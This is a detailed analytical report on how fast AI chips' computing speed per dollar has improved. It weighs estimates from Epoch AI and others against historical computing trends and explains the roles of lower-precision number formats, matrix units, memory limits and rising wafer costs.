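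The same overview gives an example that seems to contradict this. Nvidia's H100 cost about six times as much in 2022 as the P100 did in 2016, but Epoch AI says it does 17 times as much computation per dollar, which would be a doubling every 1.5 years. The figure appears to compare 16-bit speed on the P100 with 8-bit speed on the H100. The P100 reaches 19 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, while the H100 reaches about 990 with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 with 8-bit. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the gain is about ninefold, or a doubling every 1.9 years. This is still faster than 2.5 years, but it compares only two chips, and only the newer one has matrix units.

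The spending-weighted series is more useful for explaining how much computing power companies acquired. In the last quarter of 2025, they bought 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. Spending rose 1.6-fold and price-performance rose 1.8-fold, so price-performance contributed slightly more to the increase. In the previous year, spending contributed much more, rising 2.5-fold while price-performance rose 1.4-fold.

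### What is known about 2026

None of these estimates covers chips sold in 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put the growth rate at 49 percent a year, but its data series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete.

Growth in price-performance may have slowed again during 2026. Blackwell chips made up 79 percent of spending by late 2025, and average price-performance rose only about 2 percent in the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin, the next generation, and suggested there might be a lull between the two. If the average stayed level until the third quarter of 2026, growth since early 2023, measured from the first quarter to the last, would fall from 40 percent a year to 30 percent. A rapid switch to Rubin could raise growth again.

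Google's chips may have raised the average in the meantime. Epoch AI's hardware research page, *AI chips*, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs to Google in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The combined computing speed of the TPUs shipped doubled, so the average TPU was about 20 percent faster. If TPUs took a larger share of spending, the average would rise even if no chip improved.

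Peak speed may also have become a worse measure of what a dollar buys. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run finished AI models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. On this index, the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. If both figures describe the same purchases, price-performance for this kind of work improved about 1.8 times as much over the year as price-performance based on peak speed.

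## How much of the gain comes from lower precision and matrix units?

Most of the growth in AI chips' peak speed per dollar since 2016 comes from using shorter numbers and multiplying whole matrices at once. Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 offers about 144 times the peak speed per dollar of the P100 from 2016 if each chip uses the shortest numbers it supports, but only 1.6 times in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Programs that can't use short numbers or matrix units have gained very little, and memory limits many that can.

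### Why short numbers and matrix units are cheaper

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 of these small products, while two 32-bit numbers need 1,024, or 16 times as many. Real circuits come close to this ratio. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, reports that in an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit integer multiplier takes up 12 times the area of an 8-bit one and uses 16 times the energy.

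A floating-point number uses some of its bits for digits and the others for an exponent, which sets the number's scale. To multiply two numbers, the circuit multiplies their digits and adds their exponents, and the addition takes much less circuitry. FP32 has 24 binary digits and FP16 has 11, so an FP32 multiplier should be (24/11)² = 4.8 times as large as an FP16 one. In Dally's figures, it is 4.7 times as large and uses 3.4 times the energy.

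Halving the bits per number usually only doubles a chip's speed, even though it shrinks the multipliers to about a quarter of their size. This is partly because the chip also has to store and move the numbers, and halving their length only halves the memory and bandwidth they need.

Matrix units save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. For each instruction, a processor has to fetch it, decode it and fetch the numbers it needs. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiply-and-add, so about 95 percent of the energy goes on overhead. A Tensor Core instruction has the same overhead but does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to about a fifth of the total. If the instruction carries out 64 multiply-and-add steps, each step uses about 2.2 picojoules including overhead, a fourteenth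 of what it would use as a separate instruction. Since heat limits how much power a chip can use, using less energy per step lets it do more steps per second.

A matrix unit also fetches fewer numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, which would need 128 inputs if done separately. The two matrices contain only 32 numbers, and each is used in four multiplications. Nvidia enlarged the matrices in later generations, which further reduced the fetches per multiplication.

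### From FP16 to FP4

Before 2016, Nvidia's chips could handle 16-bit numbers only through software. The P100 added circuits for them, and Tensor Cores followed a year later in the V100. Dally's chart of the fastest arithmetic available for running AI models shows what each change added:

| Chip | Year | Arithmetic | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | FP32 | 3.9 |
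| M40 | 2015 | FP32 | 6.8 |
| P100 | 2016 | FP16 | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | FP16, Tensor Cores | 125 |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 8-bit integers, Tensor Cores | 261 |
| A100 | 2020 | 8-bit integers, Tensor Cores, sparsity | 1,248 |
| H100 | 2022 | FP8, Tensor Cores, sparsity | 4,000 |

The Blackwell generation added 6-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers in 2024.

Dally divides the thousandfold gain in the table into a factor of 16 from shorter numbers, 12.5 from more complex instructions such as those for matrix units, 2.5 from smaller transistors and 2 from sparsity. On a logarithmic scale, shorter numbers account for 40 percent of the gain, complex instructions for 37 percent, smaller transistors for 13 percent and sparsity for 10 percent.

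This breakdown depends on how much of the gain is attributed to shorter numbers. By the usual rule of thumb, halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 8 should make it four times as fast. Dally's factor of 16 is the square of that, which roughly matches the change in the size of a multiplier. If shorter numbers account for only a factor of four, the combined factor for the other sources must be four times as large. The share attributed to smaller transistors is probably also too low, because they made room for the matrix units.

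### Structured sparsity

Many of a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) are close to zero, and developers can often set some of them to exactly zero with little loss of accuracy. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip then does half the multiplications and can finish in half the time. Specification sheets count the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which doubles the listed peak speed.

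A model whose weights don't fit this pattern gains nothing. Developers have to prune the model to make it fit, and may have to retrain it to recover lost accuracy. For this reason, comparisons between chips usually use "dense" figures, which leave sparsity out. Qualcomm, which makes competing chips, says dense figures represent the "true hardware performance" (Qualcomm, 2025).

Including sparsity also raises the growth rate of FP16 price-performance, from 41 to 50 percent a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The difference comes from a single doubling of peak performance in 2020, so it will shrink as the series gets longer unless chips start to support sparser patterns. In FP4, sparsity raises the peak of the GB300's GPU by only a third. Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) lists 15,000 TFLOP/s for dense data and 20,000 for sparse data.

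### Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an audience that a new law was replacing Moore's. IEEE Spectrum named it after him, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog. The law has no fixed rate. Epoch AI reports that Huang's original version was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. A 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column described it as more than a doubling every two years, according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. By 2024 Nvidia was presenting a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

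Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the 2024 version of Huang's law compares different kinds of arithmetic. It starts with the P100's 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 and ends with 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity on the B200, a Blackwell chip. Their own highest estimate of growth in speed, for FP16 with sparsity, is 73 percent a year, and the apparent rate under Huang's law is nearly double that. They also consider it wrong to project the higher rate into the future, because number formats can't keep getting shorter.

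The objection is sound, but mixing formats explains only part of the gap. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four. Without it, the gain would be about 250-fold in eight years, or 100 percent a year, still well above 73 percent. The rest comes from the choice of chips. Nvidia's comparison starts with the last generation before Tensor Cores and includes only a few of the fastest chips, while Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a trend to 102 GPUs from 2007 to 2025.

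Huang's law also ignores rising prices, so even a corrected version would overstate the gain per dollar.

### Counting bits as well as operations

One way to compare chips that use different formats is to give less credit for operations on shorter numbers. Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure that the US government uses in its export controls on AI chips, does this:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

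Epoch AI's 2026 series measures speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. TPP uses dense speeds, and a chip that supports several formats gets the highest of its scores. The H100's FP16 and FP8 speeds both give a TPP of about 15,800.

According to *Back to Bits* (2025), the US government's 1991 measure of computing performance adjusted for the length of the numbers, its 2006 measure emphasised 64-bit arithmetic, and TPP brought back an adjustment for length. The paper argues that the new number formats have made a plain count of operations unsuitable for fair comparisons.

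TPP only partly corrects for lower precision, because the GB300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, not twice. Its TPP is therefore 40,000 in FP8 or FP16 but 60,000 in FP4, which is the official score.

This affects Epoch AI's estimate that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending by late 2025. Refitting the trend to the same quarterly data, using the GB300's FP8 score and leaving every other chip unchanged, gives growth of 40 percent a year. This raises the doubling time from 1.7 years to about 2.0.

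### The P100 and the GB300

The P100 and the GB300 show how much the choice of arithmetic matters. Nvidia's specifications for the GB300 NVL72 cover a rack of 72 GPUs, and most of the figures for matrix units include sparsity. The rack's 360,000 TFLOP/s in FP16, for example, works out at 5,000 per GPU with sparsity and 2,500 without. The table uses dense speeds and Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 after inflation:

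| Measure | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Gain | Gain per dollar | Doubling time per dollar (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary circuits (TFLOP/s) | 9.5 | 83 | 9 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 32-bit, with matrix units on the GB300 (TFLOP/s) | 9.5 | 1,250 | 132 | 24 | 2.0 |
| FP16, with matrix units on the GB300 (TFLOP/s) | 19 | 2,500 | 132 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Shortest format, FP16 or FP4 (TFLOP/s) | 19 | 15,000 | 789 | 144 | 1.3 |
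| TPP | 304 | 60,000 | 197 | 36 | 1.7 |
| Memory size (GB) | 16 | 288 | 18 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 732 | 8,000 | 11 | 2.0 | 9.1 |

Epoch AI's comparison of the two chips closely matches the TPP row, so it relies on the GB300's FP4 speed. In FP16, the gain per dollar is only 24-fold.

The 144-fold gain per dollar in the shortest format is the product of a 1.6-fold gain from ordinary circuits, a 15-fold gain from matrix units and a 6-fold gain from moving from 16 bits to 4. On a logarithmic scale, matrix units account for 55 percent of the total, lower precision for 36 percent and ordinary circuits for 9 percent.

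The factor of 1.6 doesn't show how far chips would have improved without matrix units, because these units take up space that Nvidia could have used for more ordinary circuits. The comparison also attributes much of the gain to matrix units because it starts with the P100, the last of Nvidia's top datacenter chips without them.

Lower precision also accounts for part of the 32-bit growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues report with matrix units. They count TensorFloat-32, the format the matrix units use for this arithmetic, as FP32. It covers the same range of sizes as FP32 but keeps only as many digits as FP16.

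High-precision performance has fallen. The GB300 reaches only about 1.4 TFLOP/s in FP64, while the H100 reached 67 in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia raised FP4 speed in this design while sacrificing FP64 and 8-bit integer performance. This tradeoff suits neural networks but makes the GB300 a poor choice for simulations that need 64-bit numbers.

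### Are short numbers good enough?

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit multiplier. This lets a block of very small weights and a block of large ones both use the full range of 4-bit values. The multiplier adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number.

Nvidia says that NVFP4 is nearly as accurate as FP8 for running finished models, often differing by less than about 1 percent. But Nvidia sells the chips, and losses on particular tasks could be larger than the average. The claim is still plausible because a finished model's weights no longer change, and developers can test the lower-precision version against the original before they use it.

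Training is harder because it changes the weights in many tiny steps, which low-precision numbers can round away. But FP8 training works at large scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, did most of the matrix multiplication for its V3 model in FP8 in 2024. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in FP4, and it scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning as a version trained in FP8. They kept some layers in 16-bit numbers, so the chip's peak FP4 speed overstates the speedup from such training.

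For many AI developers, then, the gains from moving from 16 bits to 8 are real, and so are many of the gains from 8 to 4 when they run finished models. These gains can't continue for long, because only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. Merritt reports that Dally nevertheless expects rapid progress to continue, partly through better number formats. In Dally's examples, the worst rounding error for 4-bit numbers is 33 percent with integers, 13 percent with floating-point numbers and 9 percent with a logarithmic format. A better format could make 4-bit or 2-bit numbers usable for more tasks, but it wouldn't allow more halvings.

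The gain from matrix units may also be largely over. The GB300 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, on two pieces of silicon instead of one, and is about 2.5 times as fast in FP8. Speed at a fixed precision has therefore risen no faster than the number of transistors since 2022. The further threefold gain came from moving from FP8 to FP4.

### Memory limits

Memory size and bandwidth per dollar grew less than 10 percent a year across Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, far more slowly than arithmetic per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that both grew about 6 percent a year for the fastest GPU of each year. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor, more than doubled the best available bandwidth when it arrived with the P100. But GPUs with HBM cost more, which cancelled much of the improvement per dollar.

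As a result, programs have to do more arithmetic on each byte they fetch to keep all of the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. The minimum, which is peak FP16 speed divided by memory bandwidth, is 26 operations per byte for the P100 and about 310 for the GB300.

A simple language model, for example, reads all its weights from memory to produce each new token (a word or part of a word), and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the model does one operation per byte it reads. For a single user, it could reach at most 4 percent of the P100's peak speed and 0.3 percent of the GB300's. Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them. But the GB300 needs hundreds of users to approach its peak, and it also has to store and read the text that each of them has entered.

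Shorter numbers help here too, because the same bandwidth carries more of them. From the P100 to the GB300, bandwidth per dollar doubled in bytes but rose about sevenfold in weights, which take 16 bits each on the P100 and 4.5 on the GB300. That sevenfold rise is a doubling every 3.2 years. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, also credits shorter formats with easing the memory bottleneck for large models. Lower precision can therefore help even when a program runs well below the chip's peak speed.

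Even programs that do enough arithmetic per byte may fall short of the peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia calculates its peak speeds at a clock rate that the chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. Timed tests also include improvements in software. Dally reports that in MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long computers take to train a set of models, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first results two and a half years earlier. Better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both figures apply to the same test, the new hardware contributed a factor of about 2.7. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's when both use FP16, and 6.3 times when the H100 uses FP8 and the A100 uses FP16.

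## Is AI hardware slower once the series are put on one scale?

Performance per dollar is improving much more slowly for AI chips than it did for computers in the 1980s and 1990s. The current rate is about the same as from 1945 to 1980 and higher than the average since 1850. The table gives the doubling times. Where the "Published as" column shows a different measure, the doubling time in the last column is converted from it.

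| Series | Period | Speed | Price | Published as | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1850–2006 | Computer power | Hourly cost of a clerk or machine | 19.1 percent a year, natural log | 3.6 |
| Nordhaus | 1945–2006 | Computer power | Hourly cost of a machine | 45 percent, natural log | 1.5 |
| Nordhaus | 1945–1980 | Computer power | Hourly cost of a machine | 37 percent, natural log | 1.9 |
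| Nordhaus | 1975–1985 | Computer power | Hourly cost of a machine | 21.6 percent, natural log | 3.2 |
| Nordhaus | After 1980 | Computer power | Hourly cost of a machine | 64 percent, natural log | 1.1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2000s | MIPS | Price of a machine | Tenfold in 5.6 years | 1.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2000s | FLOPS on LINPACK | Price of a machine | Tenfold in 7.7 years | 2.3 |
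| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2005–2015 | Four SPEC benchmarks | Price of a processor | 9.0 percent, base-10 log | 3.4 |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | 2015–2022 | Four SPEC benchmarks | Price of a processor | 1.4 percent, base-10 log | 21 |
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | Peak FP32 | Price of a GPU | Doubling time | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | Peak FP32 | Release price or cloud rent | Doubling time | 2.1 |
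| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68 Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | Peak FP16 | Release price, current dollars | 40.8 percent, ordinary | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, chips sold | 2023–2025 | Peak operations times bits | Chip price, weighted by spending | Doubling time | 1.7 |

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences over a decade. After ten years, a dollar would buy about 600 times as much speed at Nordhaus's rate for the period after 1980, and 40 times as much at his rate for 1945 to 1980. The four AI estimates imply gains of 17, 27, 31 and 54 times.

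### Which past?

The comparison is clearest with the years after 1980, when computing's price-performance grew about 90 percent a year in ordinary terms. The fastest estimate for AI hardware is 49 percent a year, and the top of its 90 percent confidence interval is 66 percent.

The match with the 1945 to 1980 average is less close than it appears, because that average includes part of an unusually slow decade, 1975 to 1985. Nordhaus estimated separate rates for six periods after 1945. Four were faster than every AI estimate in the table, and only the 1975 to 1985 rate was slower than every AI estimate.

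Even in that slow decade, computing may have improved at least as fast as AI chips do now. Nordhaus also compared the median machine of each decade with the median of the decade before. By this method, the slowest post-war growth was 28.8 percent a year in natural logs, between the 1970s and the 1980s. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for all GPUs.

AI chips easily beat the average since 1850, but that average includes almost a century in which computation barely got cheaper.

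Whether the price-performance of AI chips is improving faster than that of recent CPUs depends on the test and the starting date. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of CPU computation fell by almost three orders of magnitude from 2000 to 2022 on SPEC's rate tests, but by just over one order of magnitude on its speed tests. The rate tests are the fairer comparison because they measure many calculations running at once, which is how AI chips work. On those tests, CPU price-performance doubled every 2.4 to 2.5 years over the whole period, no slower than for GPUs in general. But nearly half of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, came in the first five years. From 2005 to 2022 it doubled every 3.5 to 3.8 years, so AI chips have improved faster than CPUs for most of the time that people have used them for machine learning.

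Forecasters have faced the same problem of choosing a reference period. In a 2020 estimate of when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that price-performance would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025. According to Epoch AI, Cotra described this as slower than Moore's law, which had fitted growth reasonably well until the mid-2000s, but faster than the doubling every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018.

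### Tasks and number lengths

Nordhaus rated later machines on programs for chess, compression and weather modelling, while the AI estimates use the peak speed of one kind of arithmetic. AI chips would do badly on such a wide mix of tasks. Speed per dollar in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without matrix units, rose only 1.6-fold between Nvidia's P100 and its GB300, a rate that would double it every 13 years.

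But the tests in the historical index also changed as people's uses for computers changed. By the same principle, it is reasonable to rate AI chips on matrix multiplication, because that is what their buyers need.

Counting gains from shorter numbers is harder to justify. Nordhaus noted that addition times are comparable only if the word length stays the same, and Moravec's formula assumed standard 32-bit words. The FP16 estimate switches once from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds. The FP32 estimates, which range from 2.1 to 2.5 years, are a closer match to the historical series. They suggest that AI chips have been getting cheaper slightly more slowly than computers did from 1945 to 1980.

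The historical rate also depends on the unit. The long-run doubling time for FLOPS per dollar has a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.8 years, which includes three of the four AI estimates. So AI chips have kept up with the long-run trend in FLOPS per dollar, but have improved more slowly than the one in MIPS per dollar.

The very fast progress after 1980 may therefore have been peculiar to MIPS and similar measures. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no separate FLOPS rate for those years, but other evidence suggests that floating-point arithmetic improved just as quickly. In the Wikipedia list that AI Impacts examined, the price of a billion operations per second fell by 5.7 orders of magnitude in the 18 years from 1997. Even if the doubtful last entry exaggerates that fall by a factor of ten, performance per dollar doubled every 1.2 years, though the list switches to GPUs in its later years. Flamm's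 more reliable benchmark figures for Intel's desktop processors also show floating-point speed growing at least as fast as integer speed in the late 1990s.

Peak speed could also grow faster or slower than the speed of real programs. Memory limits may have lowered the share of peak that AI programs reach, while better software has raised it. Our World in Data notes that software often brings large speed-ups without a change in hardware. Unlike peak figures, SPEC scores capture some of these gains, because testers compile the programs and a better compiler makes them run faster. Even if AI programs had doubled their share of peak speed between 2007 and 2025, this would add only about 4 percentage points a year to the natural-log rate and shorten a doubling time of 2.0 years to 1.8.

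### Whole machines and bare chips

Nordhaus priced an hour of a whole machine's time, including operating costs, while most of the AI estimates use the price of a chip. If the two measures differ by a constant factor, they grow at the same rate. For example, Nordhaus assumed that people used a computer for 2,000 hours a year, but a datacenter can run a chip for all 8,760, which gives 4.4 times as much computation per dollar. The doubling time stays the same as long as every chip in the series runs for the same number of hours.

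The growth rate does change if the chip's share of the total cost changes. If that share is s, the total cost is the chip's price divided by s, so in natural logs:

growth per dollar of total cost = growth per dollar of chip + ln(s at the end / s at the start) / years

Over a long period, even a large change in s makes little difference. Nordhaus supposed that computing parts made up all of a DEC PDP-8 in 1965 but only a quarter of a personal computer in 2005. Leaving out the other parts raised the annual fall in cost from 45 to 48 percent and shortened the doubling time from 1.5 years to 1.4.

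The same kind of change matters much more over a short period. If chips fell from 70 to 60 percent of AI companies' hardware spending between 2023 and 2025 because connecting them took more networking equipment, price-performance for the whole system would have grown about 5 percentage points a year more slowly than for the chips, and the doubling time would be 2.0 years instead of 1.7. If Nvidia's prices rose faster than those of the other equipment, the chips' share would have risen, and price-performance would have grown faster for the whole system than for the chips. Epoch AI leaves servers out of its prices, so its series can't show which happened.

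Sales of Google's TPUs to outside customers could also affect the trend. Epoch AI counts TPUs at roughly what Google pays for them, but Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling them to other companies. Those buyers will probably pay more, so the same chip will offer less speed per dollar once their purchases enter the data.

The AI estimates probably understate the rate of improvement slightly because they leave out electricity. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per watt grew 55 percent a year, compared with about 37.5 percent for speed per dollar, so the energy needed for a calculation fell faster than the price of hardware of a given speed.

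By a rough calculation, counting electricity shortens the doubling time from 2.2 years to 2.1. The fastest GPU of 2007 was rated at 171 watts and the fastest of 2025 at 1,100, while the price trend rose about 40-fold. If the newer chip costs $50,000, the older one cost a fortieth of that, and both run at rated power for four years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $600 for the older chip and $3,900 for the newer one. The combined cost of chip and electricity then rises 29-fold instead of 40-fold. Cooling would shorten the doubling time further, but it would have to use far more power than the chips to change the comparison with the 1990s.

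### Which machines count?

Nordhaus fitted a trend to every machine with usable data, so the closest comparison is with trends across all GPU models. Comparing only the best-value machines makes AI hardware's progress look slower. Price-performance doubled every 1.6 years from 1940 to 2014 in Muehlhauser and Rieber's extension of Koh and Magee's series of record-setting computers. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.95 years for the best-value GPUs in each month.

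The 1.7-year estimate has no historical counterpart, because none of the long series weights machines by how much people spent on them. In 2022 Epoch AI considered a doubling time below 2 years or above 3 implausible for GPUs. Its later 1.7-year estimate doesn't contradict this, since it measures the average purchase, covers different years and counts the GB300's unusually high 4-bit speed.

In 2018, Median Group estimated that GPU price-performance doubled every 1.5 years, which would match the post-war average. Epoch AI later found problems in the analysis, and Median Group corrected them, so the 1.5-year figure is not good evidence that GPUs have kept pace.

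### Three years against sixty

The spending-weighted series covers only 12 quarters, and its growth rate varied widely. Epoch AI reports that chips bought in 2024 offered 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 offered 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. At the first rate, price-performance would double every 3.3 years, which matches the slowest of Nordhaus's post-war decades. At the second, it would double every 1.1 years, which matches the average after 1980.

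The 18-year record of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs is long enough for a fairer comparison. Their performance per inflation-adjusted dollar has doubled about every 1.9 years in FP16 and every 2.3 years in FP32. For earlier computers, averaging Nordhaus's decade rates gives a doubling every 1.6 years from 1945 to 1965, 2.4 years from 1965 to 1985 and 1.0 years from 1985 to 2006. The GPUs have therefore improved more slowly than computers did in the first and last periods, and slightly faster than in the middle one.

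Computing's fastest two decades of improvement began soon after 1985, when someone looking back could reasonably have concluded that its fastest progress was over. The record of AI chips is about as long as each of these periods, so it can show how fast they have improved so far but is weak evidence of whether the rate will last.

### How large an error would change the answer?

The price-performance of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs rose about 700-fold in FP16 and 200-fold in FP32 between 2007 and 2025, based on Del Sozzo and colleagues' fitted trends, adjusted for inflation. The table compares these gains with 18 years of growth at each historical rate.

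| Historical rate | Gain over 18 years | Nvidia's datacenter GPUs by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, after 1980 | 100,000-fold | Much slower |
| Nordhaus, 1945–2006 | 3,300-fold | Slower |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | 1,600-fold | Slower |
| Nordhaus, 1945–1980 | 800-fold | About the same in FP16, slower in FP32 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOPS | 220-fold | Faster in FP16, about the same in FP32 |
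| Nordhaus, 1975–1985 | 50-fold | Faster, but the historical rate is uncertain |
| Nordhaus, 1850–2006 | 30-fold | Much faster |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs on rate tests, 2005–2022 | 30-fold | Much faster |

For the GPUs to match the rate after 1980, the FP16 figures would have to be missing a further 140-fold improvement. The known differences between the series are far too small to explain a gap that size. Doubling the share of peak speed that programs reach and counting electricity would together add less than a factor of three.

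The gap with the average since 1945 is much less certain, because it is a little under fivefold in FP16 and the historical index could be wrong by that much. From 1992 to 2002 alone, Nordhaus's index rose 2.7 times as much as the office benchmark he compared it with.

The strongest case that AI hardware is getting cheaper more slowly comes from matching the methods as closely as possible. With 32-bit arithmetic and a trend across all chip models, the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.1 to 2.5 years, compared with every 1.5 years for computers since 1945. Even the shortest doubling time among the main AI estimates is longer, at 1.7 years.

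The strongest argument that AI hardware isn't getting cheaper more slowly is based on floating-point arithmetic, the work that AI chips do. Their price-performance has at least kept pace with the long-run trend in FLOPS per dollar. The FP16 speed of each year's fastest Nvidia GPU also grew 69 percent a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider close to the growth in Intel's desktop processor performance in the late 1990s.

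Both sides can accept the same figures for AI chips. They disagree mainly about whether the two decades after 1985 were normal for computing or exceptional. If those decades were normal, the price-performance of AI hardware is improving more slowly than that of computers did historically. But in the preceding period, from 1945 to 1985, the price-performance of computers doubled every 1.9 years, the same rate as for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs in FP16 since 2007.

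## Why do AI chips not match the rate of the 1980s and 1990s?

AI chips have gained speed about as quickly as processors did in the late 1990s, but their prices have risen, whereas computer prices were falling then. For Nvidia's datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed grew 62.3 percent a year and release prices grew 14.8 percent a year. Price-performance, or speed per dollar, therefore grew about 41 percent a year (1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41). If prices had stayed level, it would have doubled every 1.4 years instead of every 2.0.

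The speed of Intel's desktop processors grew 58 to 64 percent a year in the late 1990s, according to Flamm. Nordhaus found that price-performance grew 84 percent a year from 1995 to 2006. If computers got about 60 percent faster each year, their real prices must have fallen about 13 percent a year to account for the difference. This inference is rough because the two samples differ. Nvidia's chip prices rose instead. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 costs almost five times as much as the best server CPUs of 2025 and uses two to three times as much power.

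Rising prices are not a complete explanation, because a GPU can cost more simply because it contains more. If Nvidia puts two chips in a package instead of one, speed and price both double and price-performance stays the same. A more useful way to split it is:

speed per dollar = (speed / transistors) × (transistors / production cost) × (production cost / price)

The last factor equals one minus the gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs. In the 1980s and 1990s the first two factors grew quickly because each new manufacturing process made transistors cheaper and, under Dennard scaling, faster. Matrix units and number formats with fewer bits have since replaced much of the lost growth in speed per transistor, but nothing comparable has replaced the fall in transistor costs.

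### The cost of a transistor

Manufacturers print many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into pieces called dies. A transistor's cost is the processing cost per unit of wafer area multiplied by the area the transistor takes up. Flamm explains that until the mid-1990s, a new manufacturing process arrived about every three years and halved that area. If the processing cost per unit of area had stayed constant, transistors would have become 21 percent cheaper every year. The industry then moved to a new process every two years, which raised that rate to almost 30 percent. At those rates, a dollar buys 26 to 41 percent more transistors each year, not counting any gain in speed.

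Processing costs did rise over this period, but only slowly, because manufacturers occasionally switched to larger wafers that hold more chips. They last did so around 2002. Intel expected to switch again for its 22-nanometre process in 2012, but the larger wafers never came. (Such names once described the smallest feature on a chip and are now mainly labels for generations.)

Intel told its shareholders that the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014. By its figures, transistors still got about 17 percent cheaper a year, because they shrank fast enough to outweigh that rise. Flamm finds the figures puzzling because they show transistors shrinking at the same rate for five generations in a row. He suspects Intel estimated them from a long-run trend.

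Around 2012, Nvidia and several other companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained publicly that their transistors were getting cheaper more slowly or not at all. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation, so five years passed between their first 28-nanometre GPUs in 2011 and their next process in 2016. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes a chart by Milind Shah of Google in which the cost of 100 million transistors has been flat or rising since the 28-nanometre generation.

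Some of the disagreement with Intel may come from counting different costs. Flamm thinks some charts showing rising costs include the fixed cost of designing a chip and making the masks used to print it, while the manufacturers' figures leave this out. He cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014.

Most of Nvidia's AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which does not publish its prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* lists the rumoured price of a wafer for each generation:

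| Process | Year | Rumoured price per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 |
| 40 nm | 2008 | $2,600 |
| 28 nm | 2014 | $3,000 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | $6,000 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $18,000–20,000 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 |
| A16 | 2026 | $45,000 |

The price of a wafer rose about 4 percent a year from 2004 to 2014 and 32 percent a year from 2014 to 2020. A company that moved from 28 to 5 nanometres therefore had to fit 5.3 times as many transistors on each wafer to keep the cost per transistor the same.

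Wafer prices for the newest processes are the least certain. PhoneArena reported that a 2-nanometre wafer would cost $22,000 to $24,000, well below the $30,000 in the table. The estimates are much closer for the generations that current AI chips use. Epoch AI puts a 5-nanometre wafer at about $17,500 and a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000.

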